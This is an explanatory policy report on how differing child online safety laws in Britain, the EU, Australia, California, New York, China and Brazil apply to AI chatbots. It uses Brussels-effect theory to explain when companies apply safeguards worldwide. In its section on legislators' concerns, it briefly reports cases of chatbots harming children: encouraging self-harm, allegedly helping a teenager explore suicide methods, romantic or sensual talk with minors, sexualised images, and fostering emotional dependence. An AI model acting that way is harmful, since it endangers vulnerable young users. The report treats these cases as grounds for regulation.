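# How differing child online safety laws shape the behaviour of global AI products

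## How child-safety law reaches an AI chatbot

Child online safety laws require internet companies to protect people under 18 from harmful material, contact and product features. Legislatures wrote most of these laws with social media and pornography sites in mind, but since 2025 several have begun to extend them to AI chatbots. The rules differ between countries and between US states, while a company such as OpenAI or Google offers roughly the same chatbot across most of the world. This raises the question of how a law in one place affects the same chatbot elsewhere, if at all.

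Companies offer general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, for many tasks. A companion chatbot is one designed to simulate friendship, romance or another continuing personal relationship, as Character.AI's was. AIBM (2025), an American research institute, separates the two, but the distinction is hard to maintain. Olunrewaju's *How countries are regulating AI companion chatbots to protect children* counts any chatbot that people can use for companionship or emotional support as a companion chatbot. The California Legislature's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), is also broad. It covers a system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses", can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots that businesses use only for jobs like customer service, video-game characters that can discuss only the game, and simple voice-controlled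 speakers. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims points out that a chatbot's purpose does not by itself determine whether the law covers it. ChatGPT may therefore be a companion chatbot in California, whatever OpenAI calls it.

### How children use chatbots, and what legislators fear

The newest figures come from Britain's communications regulator, in Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots vs. two thirds* (2026). Ofcom surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17, and their parents, in August and September 2026. According to Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), 81% of the children who use the internet had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Of those users, 53% did so for schoolwork and 9% for company or someone to talk to. The adult figure was 64%, and 35% of child users were on a chatbot daily, according to Telecompaper's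 *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*. (Telecompaper attaches the 81% to ages 11 to 17, so the exact age base is a little uncertain.)

The figures for American teenagers are similar. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed people aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025 and found that 16% had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Courthouse News reported that the sample was 1,458 teenagers, of whom 64% used chatbots and about three in ten did so daily.

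About 7% of British children online (9% of 81%) use chatbots for companionship, but they may be the children with most at stake. In a 2025 Internet Matters survey, *New report reveals how risky and unchecked AI chatbots are*, 12% of children were using chatbots because they had no one else to speak to, as were 23% of vulnerable children. Children can also use the same app for homework and for intimate conversations. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT went from helping him with homework to helping him explore methods of suicide.

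The Raine case is one of several in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis *Companion chatbots* (2026), which gives a fair picture of legislators' concerns. One concern is encouragement of self-harm. The committee also cites a Character.AI bot that suggested to a 17-year-old with autism that he cut himself to cope with sadness. Another is sexual conversation. Reuters reported that internal Meta rules let its chatbots "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". A third is emotional dependence. Diciu, reporting for the British radio station LBC, quoted the UK government's concern about "emotionally dependent relationships" between young people and chatbots. A fourth is sexualised images. Ofcom opened a formal investigation of the social network X on 12 January 2026 over images that X's chatbot Grok had created, according to the law firm Katten's *Ofcom's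 investigations into AI platforms*.

Most of this evidence comes from lawsuits, leaked documents and press reports, which show that such things happen but not how often. Ofcom's survey doesn't show how often either, because it measured use, not harm.

### Why older online laws fit chatbots badly

More than 20 American states have pornography laws that require websites to check users' ages. Most of these laws apply once a substantial share of a site's content, typically a third, is pornographic. A website's pictures and videos can be counted, but a chatbot composes each reply on the spot and can answer the same question differently the next time. Tech Policy Press' *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025) argues that this makes percentage thresholds meaningless and screening the content in advance impossible.

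Social media laws have a different gap. They deal mainly with what users post for other users to see, whereas a chatbot's harmful words come from the product itself, and there may be no other user. Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* shows how much turns on this. The Act covers services where users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), a chatbot escapes the Act if it meets all of these conditions:

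- people can interact only with the chatbot and with no other users;
- it does not search multiple websites or databases when it answers;
- it cannot generate pornographic content.

The Act oddly covers a chatbot with live web search but may not cover the same chatbot without it, even if it is just as likely to discuss self-harm with a 13-year-old. Ofcom could investigate X over Grok's images, but not the standalone Grok service in the same way. The British government acknowledges this gap in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), which opened a consultation on 8 December 2026 about bringing more chatbots into the Act. The proposals concern illegal content, so they apparently would not cover an unhealthy but lawful attachment to a chatbot.

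Privacy makes these problems worse. Other people can see and report a social media post, but usually only the user and the company have a record of a chatbot conversation, which can last for hours. Harm can also build up without any single message breaking a rule. *Children of the Digital Age* suggests that a child who asks a chatbot to settle every quarrel with friends may come to depend on it, though each reply is harmless and researchers don't yet know how common the pattern is. A regulator who wants to know what a chatbot tells children has to obtain the company's records or pose as a child and test it.

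In one respect, though, chatbots are easier to regulate than social networks. A social network has to police posts by millions of strangers, while a chatbot company controls the system that produces every reply. The company can therefore make a single change to how the chatbot talks to all its teenage users.

### The legal tools

Legislators have four main tools, and most laws combine them.

**Content duties** require a company to prevent particular output. Their wording matters because a chatbot's replies vary by chance. SB 243 requires "reasonable measures" to stop a companion chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for a user the company knows is a minor. A later California bill, SB 300, proposed a flat duty to prevent such material, and industry groups including TechNet objected that this changed the legal standard. They have a point, at least about the stakes, because no filter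 catches everything. Under a flat duty, even a rare failure could be a violation, and SB 243 lets an injured person sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

**Design duties** govern how the product works, whatever the conversation is about. SB 243 requires a chatbot to remind known minors every three hours that they should take a break and that it is not human. Broader versions impose a duty of care, which legally obliges the company to foresee and reduce harm to users but leaves it to work out how. A duty of care suits chatbots better than a list of forbidden content, but Tech Policy Press says such risk-based rules are underspecified and may be hard to enforce.

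**Limits on access** keep children away from a product or feature altogether. Australia bars under-16s from having social media accounts. California's AB 1064 would have barred companion chatbots for children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2025, worried that it might amount to a total ban on minors' use.

**Age assurance** duties require companies to find out which users are children, and the other tools often depend on them. SB 243's rules for minors apply only when the operator "knows" that the user is a minor, which on its face gives companies a reason not to ask. A separate California law limits this by treating a developer that receives an age signal from an app store or operating system as knowing the user's age range, even if the developer ignores the signal.

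Age assurance means any method of finding out whether a user is a child or an adult. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods roughly as follows. Age verification relies on a reliable record, such as an identity document or a bank's customer data. Age estimation guesses a person's age from the body, usually from a photograph of the face. Age prediction, which Lueks and colleagues call age inference, guesses the user's age group from behaviour on the service. Parental consent requires a parent's approval for access. Lueks and colleagues leave out self-declaration, in which users type in a birth date, because nobody checks the answer. According to Olunrewaju, however, many chatbot companies mainly rely on self-declaration to enforce their usual minimum age of 13.

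The choice of method affects whether products differ by country. Verification needs documents, which vary between countries. German law, for instance, requires people to hold an identity document only from the age of 16. Estimation and prediction need no documents, so a company can run the same system in many countries, but these methods make more mistakes. Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code, a set of data-protection standards for services that children are likely to use, lets a company avoid sorting users by age if it treats everybody as a child. Adults would then get the child's product too, which is presumably why few companies with adult customers would want this option.

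### Reaching a company abroad

Many of the companies are based outside the jurisdictions that regulate them, but neither the UK nor the California test for coverage depends on where a company has its headquarters. Under section 4 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a social media or search service has "links with the United Kingdom" if it has a significant number of UK users, if the UK is one of its target markets, or if people in the UK can use it and there are reasonable grounds to believe that its content poses a material risk of significant harm to them. California's SB 243 defines an operator more simply, as anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state.

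A regulator can investigate a chatbot company even when only a small share of its users are in the regulator's country. Ofcom has investigated Novi, a companion chatbot company, over its compliance with the age-check rules for pornography. According to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service*, Novi had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide in late 2025, including 100,000 to 300,000 in Britain. British users therefore made up about 1.5% to 4.6% of the total.

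Some legal systems do consider where a company is based. When France's media regulator ordered the blocking of pornography sites without proper age checks, operators in other EU countries argued that a service is subject to the law of its home state. An administrative court temporarily suspended the blocking in June 2025, according to Baker McKenzie. A regulator may also have legal authority over a company but little power to enforce it. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. That should deter a firm with a large business to lose, but it may not deter the owner of an obscure website who has no money or staff in Britain. In the month after Britain began enforcing age checks for pornography, sites that ignored the rule had large increases in British visitors, according to Tech Policy Press.

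### What the company can do

These laws apply to companies based elsewhere, but they protect only local users. For example, California does not require break reminders for a teenager in Ohio, and Britain does not require age checks for a user in Brazil. The company mostly decides how to treat users outside a law's jurisdiction, and it has three basic options.

A company facing a strict local law can apply its rule everywhere, even where no law demands it. Scholars call this the Brussels effect when it happens through the market. The company can also vary the product by place, for example by showing a reminder required in California only to users who appear to be there. Or it can withdraw a service or feature, usually by geoblocking, which means denying access to users who appear to be in a certain place. Local versions and geoblocking both depend on knowing where users are. Users can disguise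 their location with a VPN, a service that routes their traffic through another place, and some did so after Louisiana and other states introduced age checks for pornography.

Splitting a product by age is different from splitting it by place, though the two are easy to confuse. A company that gives every under-18 in the world a restricted chatbot has two versions of its product, but it has changed the product everywhere. Companies can also apply some safeguards worldwide and others only locally, for example by predicting ages everywhere but asking for identity documents only where the law requires them. A single verdict on a company can therefore mislead, and it makes more sense to assess each safeguard separately.

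No single kind of evidence settles how companies respond to differing child-safety laws. Economic and legal theory predicts when one global product will be cheaper than several local ones. Legal texts establish what each place requires, which is needed to tell whether a company has gone beyond its duty. Statistical studies measure how users and sites reacted to earlier laws, though mostly for pornography and social media. Company announcements give the date of a change and the countries it covers, but the company chooses which reason to give. Tests can compare what a chatbot tells a child's account in two countries, if the testers repeat each question often enough to allow for chance. Enforcement records show what regulators made companies do in the cases they chose to pursue.

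The hardest part is determining why a company changed its product. If a company adds a safeguard worldwide a month after one country passes a law, the law may be the reason, but so may a lawsuit by a dead teenager's parents or bad press. In 2025, chatbot companies faced all three within a few months.

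## When one country's rule changes a product everywhere

Scholars studied how one place's rules spread through trade long before chatbots existed, often using California as an example. The state has strict consumer and environmental rules and a market that few manufacturers want to give up. A manufacturer that has redesigned a product for California often finds it cheaper to sell the new design in every state than to keep making the old one as well. In her article *The Brussels Effect* (2012), the Columbia law professor Anu Bradford extended this reasoning to the European Union. She expanded the article into a book of the same name in 2020. According to Patrin's review, *Anu Bradford, The Brussels Effect* (2021), the core theory was already in the article and the book mainly adds evidence.

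### Bradford's five conditions

A place needs a large market before it can set rules for the world. Whether a company adapts depends on how much it sells there compared with elsewhere, and how much adapting would cost. In *Exporting Standards* (2014), a shorter version of the article, Bradford gives the example of an EU directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars. Japanese and Korean carmakers adapted because they sold many cars in Europe, while American carmakers, which sold almost none there, hardly changed.

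The place also needs regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish companies that break them. Its lawmakers must want strict rules too, because a company that already meets a stricter rule elsewhere has nothing to change. If two places are each strictest on a different point, a company that can't separate its markets may end up with a product stricter than either place requires. For example, a chatbot company might combine one state's break reminders with another country's age checks.

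The fourth condition is that the rule applies to something that can't easily move away, which Bradford calls an inelastic target. Traders can avoid a tax on financial transactions by trading in another country, but consumers mostly stay where they are. Children can still avoid an age check by using a VPN to appear to be abroad, so chatbot users can escape a country's rules somewhat more easily than car buyers can.

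These four conditions explain only why a company obeys a rule in the place that made it. The fifth, non-divisibility, explains why the company would apply the rule elsewhere too, and in an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), Bradford said that it "does the most analytical work in the theory". A product is non-divisible if the company can't make different versions for different places, or can't do so at a reasonable cost. There are three main reasons this can happen:

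- Legal: companies can't merge in one country and stay separate in another. When the EU blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the deal was dead worldwide, although American authorities had approved it.
- Technical: Bradford wrote in 2014 that Google had to adjust its data practices globally because it found it hard to isolate the data it collected in Europe.
- Economic: Dow Chemical could have made separate products for Europe, but chose to make everything to the EU's chemical standard because a single production process is cheaper.

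Companies can easily vary other products and practices by country. Film distributors used region codes to sell different DVDs in different places, and a company can pay different minimum wages in different countries. Patrin notes that companies can often vary food too, because tastes differ.

All of this concerns de facto convergence, in which companies apply one jurisdiction's rule in places that do not require it. In de jure convergence, other legislatures adopt similar laws. The first can lead to the second, because a company that has already paid to meet a strict rule may lobby for the same rule at home so that its competitors have to pay as well. If California and Britain both require a safeguard, a company that provides it in both places is obeying the law in each, so its behaviour is not evidence of de facto convergence.

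### What researchers expected for AI

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied the theory to the EU's AI Act, which was then a draft. They expected only some parts of it to change products abroad, most likely the duties that a company pays for once, that affect an early stage of development, or that customers see as a sign of quality. These included duties on risk management, documentation, accuracy and cybersecurity. They also thought the Act might change some foundation models, the large general models on which companies build many products, especially if complying meant training them differently.

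They expected rules on government uses of AI and on credit scoring to have much less effect outside Europe, because those markets are mostly regional. They also expected most bans to change products only in Europe, since a company can obey a ban by not offering the product there.

The EU's draft AI Act required companies to tell people when they were talking to a chatbot. Showing such a notice costs companies little, whether they do it everywhere or only in Europe, so Siegmann and Anderljung expected the rule to have a weak effect elsewhere unless customers came to see the notice as a sign of honesty. The policy researcher Alex Engler, whom they cite, thought a worldwide effect was more likely. The closest precedent was California's 2018 bot disclosure law, but Siegmann and Anderljung found no published evaluation of whether it had changed anything outside California.

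The other forecast concerned the draft's ban on manipulating people in ways that cause harm, including by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age. Siegmann and Anderljung made a partial exception for this ban, because a company might have to rebuild a system to ensure it didn't manipulate anyone. They had social media recommendations in mind, but their reasoning seems to apply at least as well to a companion chatbot that keeps a lonely teenager talking for hours.

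### Where a company can split a chatbot

Whether a rule spreads depends a lot on which part of the product it affects. A company can make a chatbot behave differently at six points, from the earliest stage of development to the latest:

1. Training. The company trains a model on a huge amount of text and then adjusts its behaviour with further training, called fine-tuning. It might train the model to respond to talk of suicide by encouraging the user to get help. A separate model for one country would mean repeating at least the fine-tuning and the tests.
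2. System instructions. These are hidden text that the company puts before a conversation. Adding a line about how to treat a 15-year-old in a certain country costs almost nothing, though the model may not always follow it.
3. Filters. Separate programs check the user's messages or the chatbot's replies and block some of them. The company can make them stricter for some users.
4. Feature switches. The company can turn off image generation, memory or romantic characters for some accounts.
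5. Account age settings. The account records the user's age group, which determines the instructions, filters and features that the user gets. The cut-off can be 16 in one country and 18 in another.
6. App-store listing. The company chooses the countries in which people can download the app. Removing the app from a store doesn't block the company's website.

Siegmann and Anderljung call splitting a product at an early stage "early forking" and expect it to be expensive, because the company has to maintain two systems. Changes to training are therefore the most likely to reach users everywhere. Late forking is much cheaper. For example, Tesla limited Autopilot in Europe with a software update and didn't change its cars elsewhere.

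A company can train a model to follow different instructions for different users, so even a change in training does not have to produce the same behaviour everywhere. Changes made after training are easy to make individually but become harder to manage as they accumulate. Ten independent on/off settings give 1,024 possible combinations, and the company can't test all of them each time it updates the model. Companies therefore have a reason to offer a few standard packages, such as an adult mode and a teenage mode, rather than a different chatbot for each jurisdiction.

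### Working out where a user is

A company that makes a local version has several ways to tell where a user is. The user's IP address usually shows the country but is less reliable for the state, and a VPN hides the address. The account may contain a phone number or a country that the user has stated. The app-store storefront shows the country in which the user has registered with Apple or Google, but not the state. A payment card's billing address is more precise, but many children presumably use a free account or a parent's card.

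It is thus harder to tell which American state a user is in than which country, and harder to locate children than paying adults. Siegmann and Anderljung expected these costs to be low because they thought regulators would accept a good-faith effort, such as checking the user's IP address. Companies would then have little to fear from locating some users wrongly, but if regulators fine them for every child whose location they get wrong, the case for a single worldwide version gets stronger.

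### A decision rule

Siegmann and Anderljung compare the profits a company would make outside the EU in two cases. If it sells the EU-compliant product there, it earns the revenue from that product minus the cost of compliance for each extra customer. If it sells a separate product, it may earn more revenue, but it has to pay for duplicated work and for meeting any other local rules. The cost of developing the compliant version does not affect the comparison, because the company has already paid it to stay in the EU.

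A simplified version of their comparison gives a rule that works for any jurisdiction. The company applies a safeguard everywhere if

L < S + M

where L is the value it would lose each year by applying the safeguard in places that don't require it, S is the yearly cost of a separate version, and M is the expected penalty for placing users wrongly (the chance of a penalty times its size). If L is larger, the company makes a local version.

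The company also has to decide whether to stay. Let P be its yearly profit in the regulated place before compliance, and C the cost of complying there, including any customers it loses. It withdraws if P is less than C plus either L or S + M, whichever is smaller. In other words, it leaves if even the cheapest way of staying loses money. (This ignores the small cost of blocking a country and the risk that some users get round the block.)

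Here is the rule at work. All the figures are invented, in millions of dollars a year.

| | Large general-purpose chatbot: safer replies for teenagers | Large general-purpose chatbot: identity documents from everyone | Small companion app: identity documents from everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Profit in the regulated country (P) | 400 | 400 | 0.3 |
| Cost of complying there (C) | 10 | 60 | 0.2 |
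| Loss if applied elsewhere (L) | 6 | 300 | 2 |
| Separate version (S) | 8 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Expected penalty for misplacing users (M) | 5 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Result | Apply everywhere | Local version | Withdraw |

The large company gives teenagers everywhere the safer replies that one country requires, because this loses it $6 million and a separate version would cost it $13 million. The same country also requires identity documents, but demanding them from every user in the world would lose the company $300 million, so it does this only where it must. The expected penalty would have to rise from $5 million to more than $295 million to change that decision.

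The small app would lose money by staying. Its cheapest option is a local version, which costs $150,000 on top of the $200,000 for compliance, and it earns only $300,000 in the country. If the rule required only a break reminder, the app would stay and show the reminder to everyone, because that would lose it $10,000 elsewhere, while a separate version would cost $30,000. Small companies have fewer engineers to spare for local versions, so they may be quicker than large ones to adopt cheap rules worldwide. They may also be quicker to leave countries with expensive rules.

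New laws elsewhere also affect the decision, because L includes only the places that do not require the safeguard and so shrinks whenever another legislature adopts the same law. For a cheap safeguard, a few such laws may be enough to make a separate version pointless. For the identity documents in the example, countries accounting for about 97% of the $300 million at stake would have to pass the law before the company applied the safeguard everywhere.

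### Splitting by age as well as by place

Bradford's examples mostly involve dividing products by place. Child-safety rules let a company divide its users by age too, and this changes the calculation.

Suppose a country bans sexual role-play between chatbots and children. If the company can't tell who is a child, it has to remove role-play for everybody, and doing so worldwide might lose it $50 million from adults (again an invented figure). If it can predict users' ages, it can restrict only suspected children, and doing this worldwide might lose it $3 million. If a separate version for that country costs $13 million, as in the first column of the table, the company would apply the restriction everywhere if it can predict ages, and only in that country if it can't. Age assurance can therefore help a restriction spread by making it cheaper to apply where no law requires it.

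A company can respond to one country's ban by introducing age checks worldwide without applying the ban elsewhere. Once accounts have an age label, the company can attach different rules to the label in different countries. For example, if one country bars under-16s from companion chatbots, the company might predict users' ages worldwide, shut out under-16s in that country and give those in other countries a milder version for teenagers.

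Age prediction should spread between countries much more readily than age verification. Siegmann and Anderljung distinguish fixed costs, which a company pays once, from variable costs, which grow with the number of users. Their example is human content moderators, of whom Facebook reportedly had between 15,000 and 35,000 in 2021. Age prediction is mostly a fixed cost, and most adults never notice it. Verifying age with documents typically costs money each time and puts some users off.

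Age prediction misclassifies some adults as children, and those adults need a way to prove their age, perhaps with a document or a photograph. A company that predicts ages worldwide may therefore introduce some document checks where no law requires them, though only for a minority of users.

### Objections to the theory

The most obvious objection is that lawsuits and bad press can also push a company towards a single worldwide standard. A company sued over a teenager's death has good reason to change its chatbot everywhere another family could sue. Newspapers can embarrass a company that protects children in one country but not in another, much as consumer groups have criticised Nestlé for lower standards in some developing countries. Apple and Google can also impose conditions on apps in many countries at once.

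A European law can also change an American product through the threat of lawsuits in the United States. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that a company may discover a danger while doing a risk assessment that EU law requires. American courts might then hold that the company had good reason to believe the same danger existed in the United States. Siegmann and Anderljung add, speculatively, that the same legal risk could instead lead some companies to keep their European and American products different enough that a fault in one is weak evidence of a fault in the other.

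The theory can also become circular. In the 2021 interview, Bradford said that some companies could divide their products but keep them uniform to protect a global brand. This is plausible, but if reputation counts as a kind of non-divisibility, anyone can explain any worldwide change by calling the product non-divisible after the fact. A fair test requires judging how divisible a safeguard is before looking at what companies did with it. The six layers above allow at least a rough judgement.

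Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, object that companies follow European rules because they fear fines and exclusion, not because they admire European values. They note that Meta gets roughly a quarter of its revenue from Europe and received a €1.2 billion privacy fine in 2023. This may be a good argument against treating compliance as moral endorsement, but it does little to weaken the economic theory. Bradford wrote in 2014 that companies would often prefer a different rule and adapt because refusing costs more.

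The theory also assumes that a single product can comply with the law everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung acknowledge that they treat an EU-compliant product as legal everywhere else, and that incompatible laws would undermine the effect. Child safety laws could easily create such conflicts. A company may have to collect more information to establish users' ages in one place than privacy law allows in another. It would then have to offer different versions of its product, even if a single version were cheaper.

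The most important objection for chatbots is probably that companies are increasingly able to make separate versions for different markets. Siegmann and Anderljung published their report in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, and treated it as an open question how far fine-tuning and filters could shape a model's behaviour. Companies can now change a great deal with system instructions alone. In the example above, the large company would give teenagers the safer replies only where the law required it if the cost of a separate version fell from $8 million to less than $1 million. Bradford anticipated something like this, noting that companies that can't divide their products have an incentive to develop technology that lets them do so. Once a company has built the systems for one local version, the next one also costs less. The first strict child-safety laws might therefore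 change chatbots worldwide, while similar laws passed a few years later might change them only locally.

### What the theory predicts

The theory is useful only if evidence could show it to be wrong. Applied to child safety, it makes these predictions:

- Companies will apply changes to how chatbots talk to teenagers in most or all of their markets. A teenager's account should get similar answers about self-harm in a country with a strict law and in one without. Large, consistent differences would count against this.
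- Age prediction will spread well beyond the places that require age assurance, while mandatory document checks for all users will stay local. If large companies start demanding documents from everyone in the world, the theory has missed something important.
- Bans on access and on popular features will stay in the places that impose them.
- Small companion apps will withdraw from regulated places more often than large general-purpose chatbots, particularly from places where they have few customers.
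- If laws are the main cause, worldwide changes will cluster around the dates when laws pass or take effect, and companies that nobody has sued will make them too. If the changes instead follow lawsuits and scandals, and only the companies involved make them, regulation deserves less of the credit.
- If divisibility is rising, companies will respond to later laws with local versions more often than they did to earlier laws of similar cost.

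## What the main laws require of a chatbot

The table below compares ten laws and codes, in force or passed by December 2026, that affect what chatbots may do with children. Nearly all treat anyone under 18 as a child, and some set extra limits for younger children.

| Law | Chatbots covered | Who counts as a child | What it forbids or requires | Age check | Enforcer and maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
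| UK Online Safety Act | Those that connect users, search the web or can generate pornography | Under 18 | Keep children from pornography and from content encouraging suicide, self-harm or eating disorders | "Highly effective" check on some services that allow such content | Ofcom; £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue |
| Australia's codes (since March 2026) | Generative AI services, including companions | Under 18 | No sexually explicit, very violent or self-harm material for children | Confirm users are 18 before they reach such material | eSafety; A$49.5 million |
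| Australia's Digital Duty of Care Act (passed November 2026) | Online services including chatbots, but not low-risk small businesses | Under 18 | Reduce foreseeable harm, including simulated intimacy that fosters dependence | Age assurance and access controls | eSafety and private lawsuits; 5% of global revenue |
| EU Digital Services Act | ChatGPT, as a very large service; platforms open to minors | Under 18 | Assess and reduce risks to minors | Depends on the risk | European Commission and national regulators; 6% of worldwide turnover |
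| EU AI Act | AI systems offered in the EU | No fixed age | No harmful manipulation or exploitation of a person's age | None | Mostly national authorities; €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| California SB 243 (since January 2026) | Those able to meet social needs over several conversations | Under 18, if the company knows | Break reminders; measures against sexual images | None | Private lawsuits; actual damages or $1,000 per violation |
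| California SB 1119 (mostly from July 2027) | As in SB 243 | Under 18, with some differences at 16 | Measures against 14 behaviours; limits on time and memory | Determine every user's age or protect everyone as a child | Public prosecutors, $15,000 per child per violation; private lawsuits |
| New York S9051B (from January 2027) | Generative AI that gives ongoing, adaptive responses | Under 18 | None of 12 kinds of feature | Establish that a user is an adult before offering the features | Attorney general; $25,000 per violation |
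| China's measures (since July 2026) | Those offering continuing emotional interaction | Under 18; parental consent under 14 | No virtual relatives or partners for minors | Identify minors | Several state agencies; 200,000 yuan, or closure of the service |
| Brazil's Law 15.211 (since March 2026) | Digital services that minors are likely to use | Under 18 | Keep minors from adult material; discourage compulsive use | Reliable check for adult material | Data protection agency; 10% of Brazilian revenue, up to R$50 million per violation |

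A company with worldwide revenue of $20 billion a year could be fined up to $2 billion in Britain, $1.2 billion under the EU's Digital Services Act and $1 billion under Australia's new Act. California sets no overall limit, and a negligent violation carries a penalty of up to $5,000 per affected child, so one affecting 200,000 children could also cost $1 billion. In China the largest fine is about $30,000, though the authorities can also shut the service down.

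### Britain and the European Union: rules made for other services

The Online Safety Act mainly regulates kinds of content. A service on which users share material must use highly effective age assurance to keep children away from pornography and from content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, unless it bans that content for everyone. A chatbot that the Act covers only as a search service has a lighter duty to minimise the risk that children come across such content. For both kinds of service, the Act's definition of pornography excludes text-only material. The pornography rules therefore cover a chatbot that draws a sexual scene for a 14-year-old, but may not cover one that writes the same scene as role-play.

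The British government spent 2026 considering broader rules. In March it began a consultation on children's digital wellbeing, which considered new restrictions on AI chatbots, stronger age assurance and limits on risky features (Radin, 2026). In September the responsible minister, Lisa Nandy, told Parliament about the government's next steps on protecting children online (Hansard, *Online Safety*, 2026). The government's later proposals would bring more chatbots under the Act, but only for illegal content.

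The EU's Digital Services Act regulates how companies manage risk. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission added ChatGPT to this group in August 2026. OpenAI had earlier reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search function alone.

The extra duties begin four months after a company is listed, which for ChatGPT means around December 2026. Each year OpenAI must assess whether the service endangers minors or people's physical and mental well-being, take reasonable measures against the risks it finds, and pay for an independent audit. The Act suggests age verification and parental controls as possible measures but does not require the chatbot to give any particular reply. OpenAI could therefore meet its duty with different safeguards from those California requires, if the Commission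 accepts its reasoning.

Article 28 of the Act separately requires online platforms open to minors to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025, which are not binding, explain how. They reject self-declaration as a way of checking age and recommend stronger checks for riskier services. They also recommend that platforms keep built-in chatbots off by default for minors and not push minors to use them. Article 28 covers services that spread users' content to the public, so it fits a chatbot inside a social network better than a private conversation with ChatGPT.

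The EU's AI Act applies to chatbots of any size. It bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, if this materially distorts the person's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A regulator doesn't have to prove that the company intended this effect, but it would still be difficult to show that a chatbot distorted a particular teenager's behaviour and that significant harm was likely to follow. The Act also requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

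### Australia: from forbidden material to emotional dependence

Australia's industry associations drafted the current codes, and eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, registered and enforces them. Under the codes, a companion chatbot that can generate sexually explicit, very violent or self-harm material must confirm that a user is at least 18 before giving access to it. According to eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*, a company can do this either when the user logs on or when the user asks for the material. The check apparently isn't needed if the chatbot can't produce such material, so a company can either check Australians' ages or prevent the chatbot from producing the material for anyone.

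The codes also require companies to choose a method whose effect on users' privacy is proportionate to the safety objective, according to eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide*. The same announcement reported anecdotes of children as young as 10 spending up to five hours a day talking to AI companions. The codes do little about this if the conversations contain nothing sexual, violent or connected with self-harm.

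The September draft of Australia's Digital Duty of Care Act would have required online services to provide a safe online environment as far as "reasonably practicable", according to the law firm Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026). The draft listed material that companies must protect all users from, and further material that they must protect children from. The Australian Government's draft, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), also provided for repealing the industry codes. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) confirms that the legislation supersedes the codes and adds addictive features to the risks that companies must assess each year.

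On 28 October the House of Representatives accepted a late amendment by the independent MP Kate Chaney that added emotional dependence to the bill. It covers chatbots that imitate emotional closeness and also encourage a child to depend on them instead of on people. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026), a blog post quoting the Guardian, points out that this is narrower than a ban on intimacy, because it covers only chatbots that do both. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* adds that the amendment does not bar children from using chatbots.

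The Senate amended the bill further before it passed on 25 November, so the final clause may differ from the House's wording. The reported changes mostly concern penalties, user controls and the right to sue, which suggests the clause survived. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026) confirms that the law covers AI chatbots. It says the Greens, a minor party whose votes the government needed, had the maximum penalty raised from A$109 million to 5% of global revenue.

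The Greens also secured a right for users to sue over harm. *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) quotes the Melbourne law lecturer Tina Popa, who argues that private lawsuits may influence the largest companies more than regulators' fines do. This seems likely where many families have similar complaints, although each family would still have to show that the product caused the harm. The law may not last, because the opposition leader has promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. Companies therefore have some reason to comply through easily reversed changes, such as system instructions, rather than by retraining a model.

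### California and New York: rules about the reply itself

Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. It keeps the SB 243 rules that apply to users of all ages, including the duty to have a protocol for conversations about suicide, and replaces those specific to minors with much more detailed ones. The law firm ZwillGen's guide, *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), concludes that the law probably covers some general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps, because its definition depends on what a chatbot can do.

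Under SB 1119 a company can no longer benefit from not knowing that a user is a minor. It must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Eichen and Leong describe how determining age will work:

1. The phone's operating system asks for the user's age when someone sets up an account.
2. When the user downloads and opens the chatbot's app, the company must request an age signal. This puts the user in one of four groups: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult.
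3. If there is no usable signal, typically because the user has opened the chatbot in a web browser, the company must reasonably determine the user's age in another way. Draft state regulations would allow facial estimation and identity documents but not self-declaration.

A company that excludes children has to do little more than check ages and publish how it does so. One that admits them has many more duties from July 2027. According to the text published by the Californian news organisation CalMatters (2026), it must switch off push notifications and most memory of earlier conversations by default, and limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent whose account is linked to the child's can change these settings.

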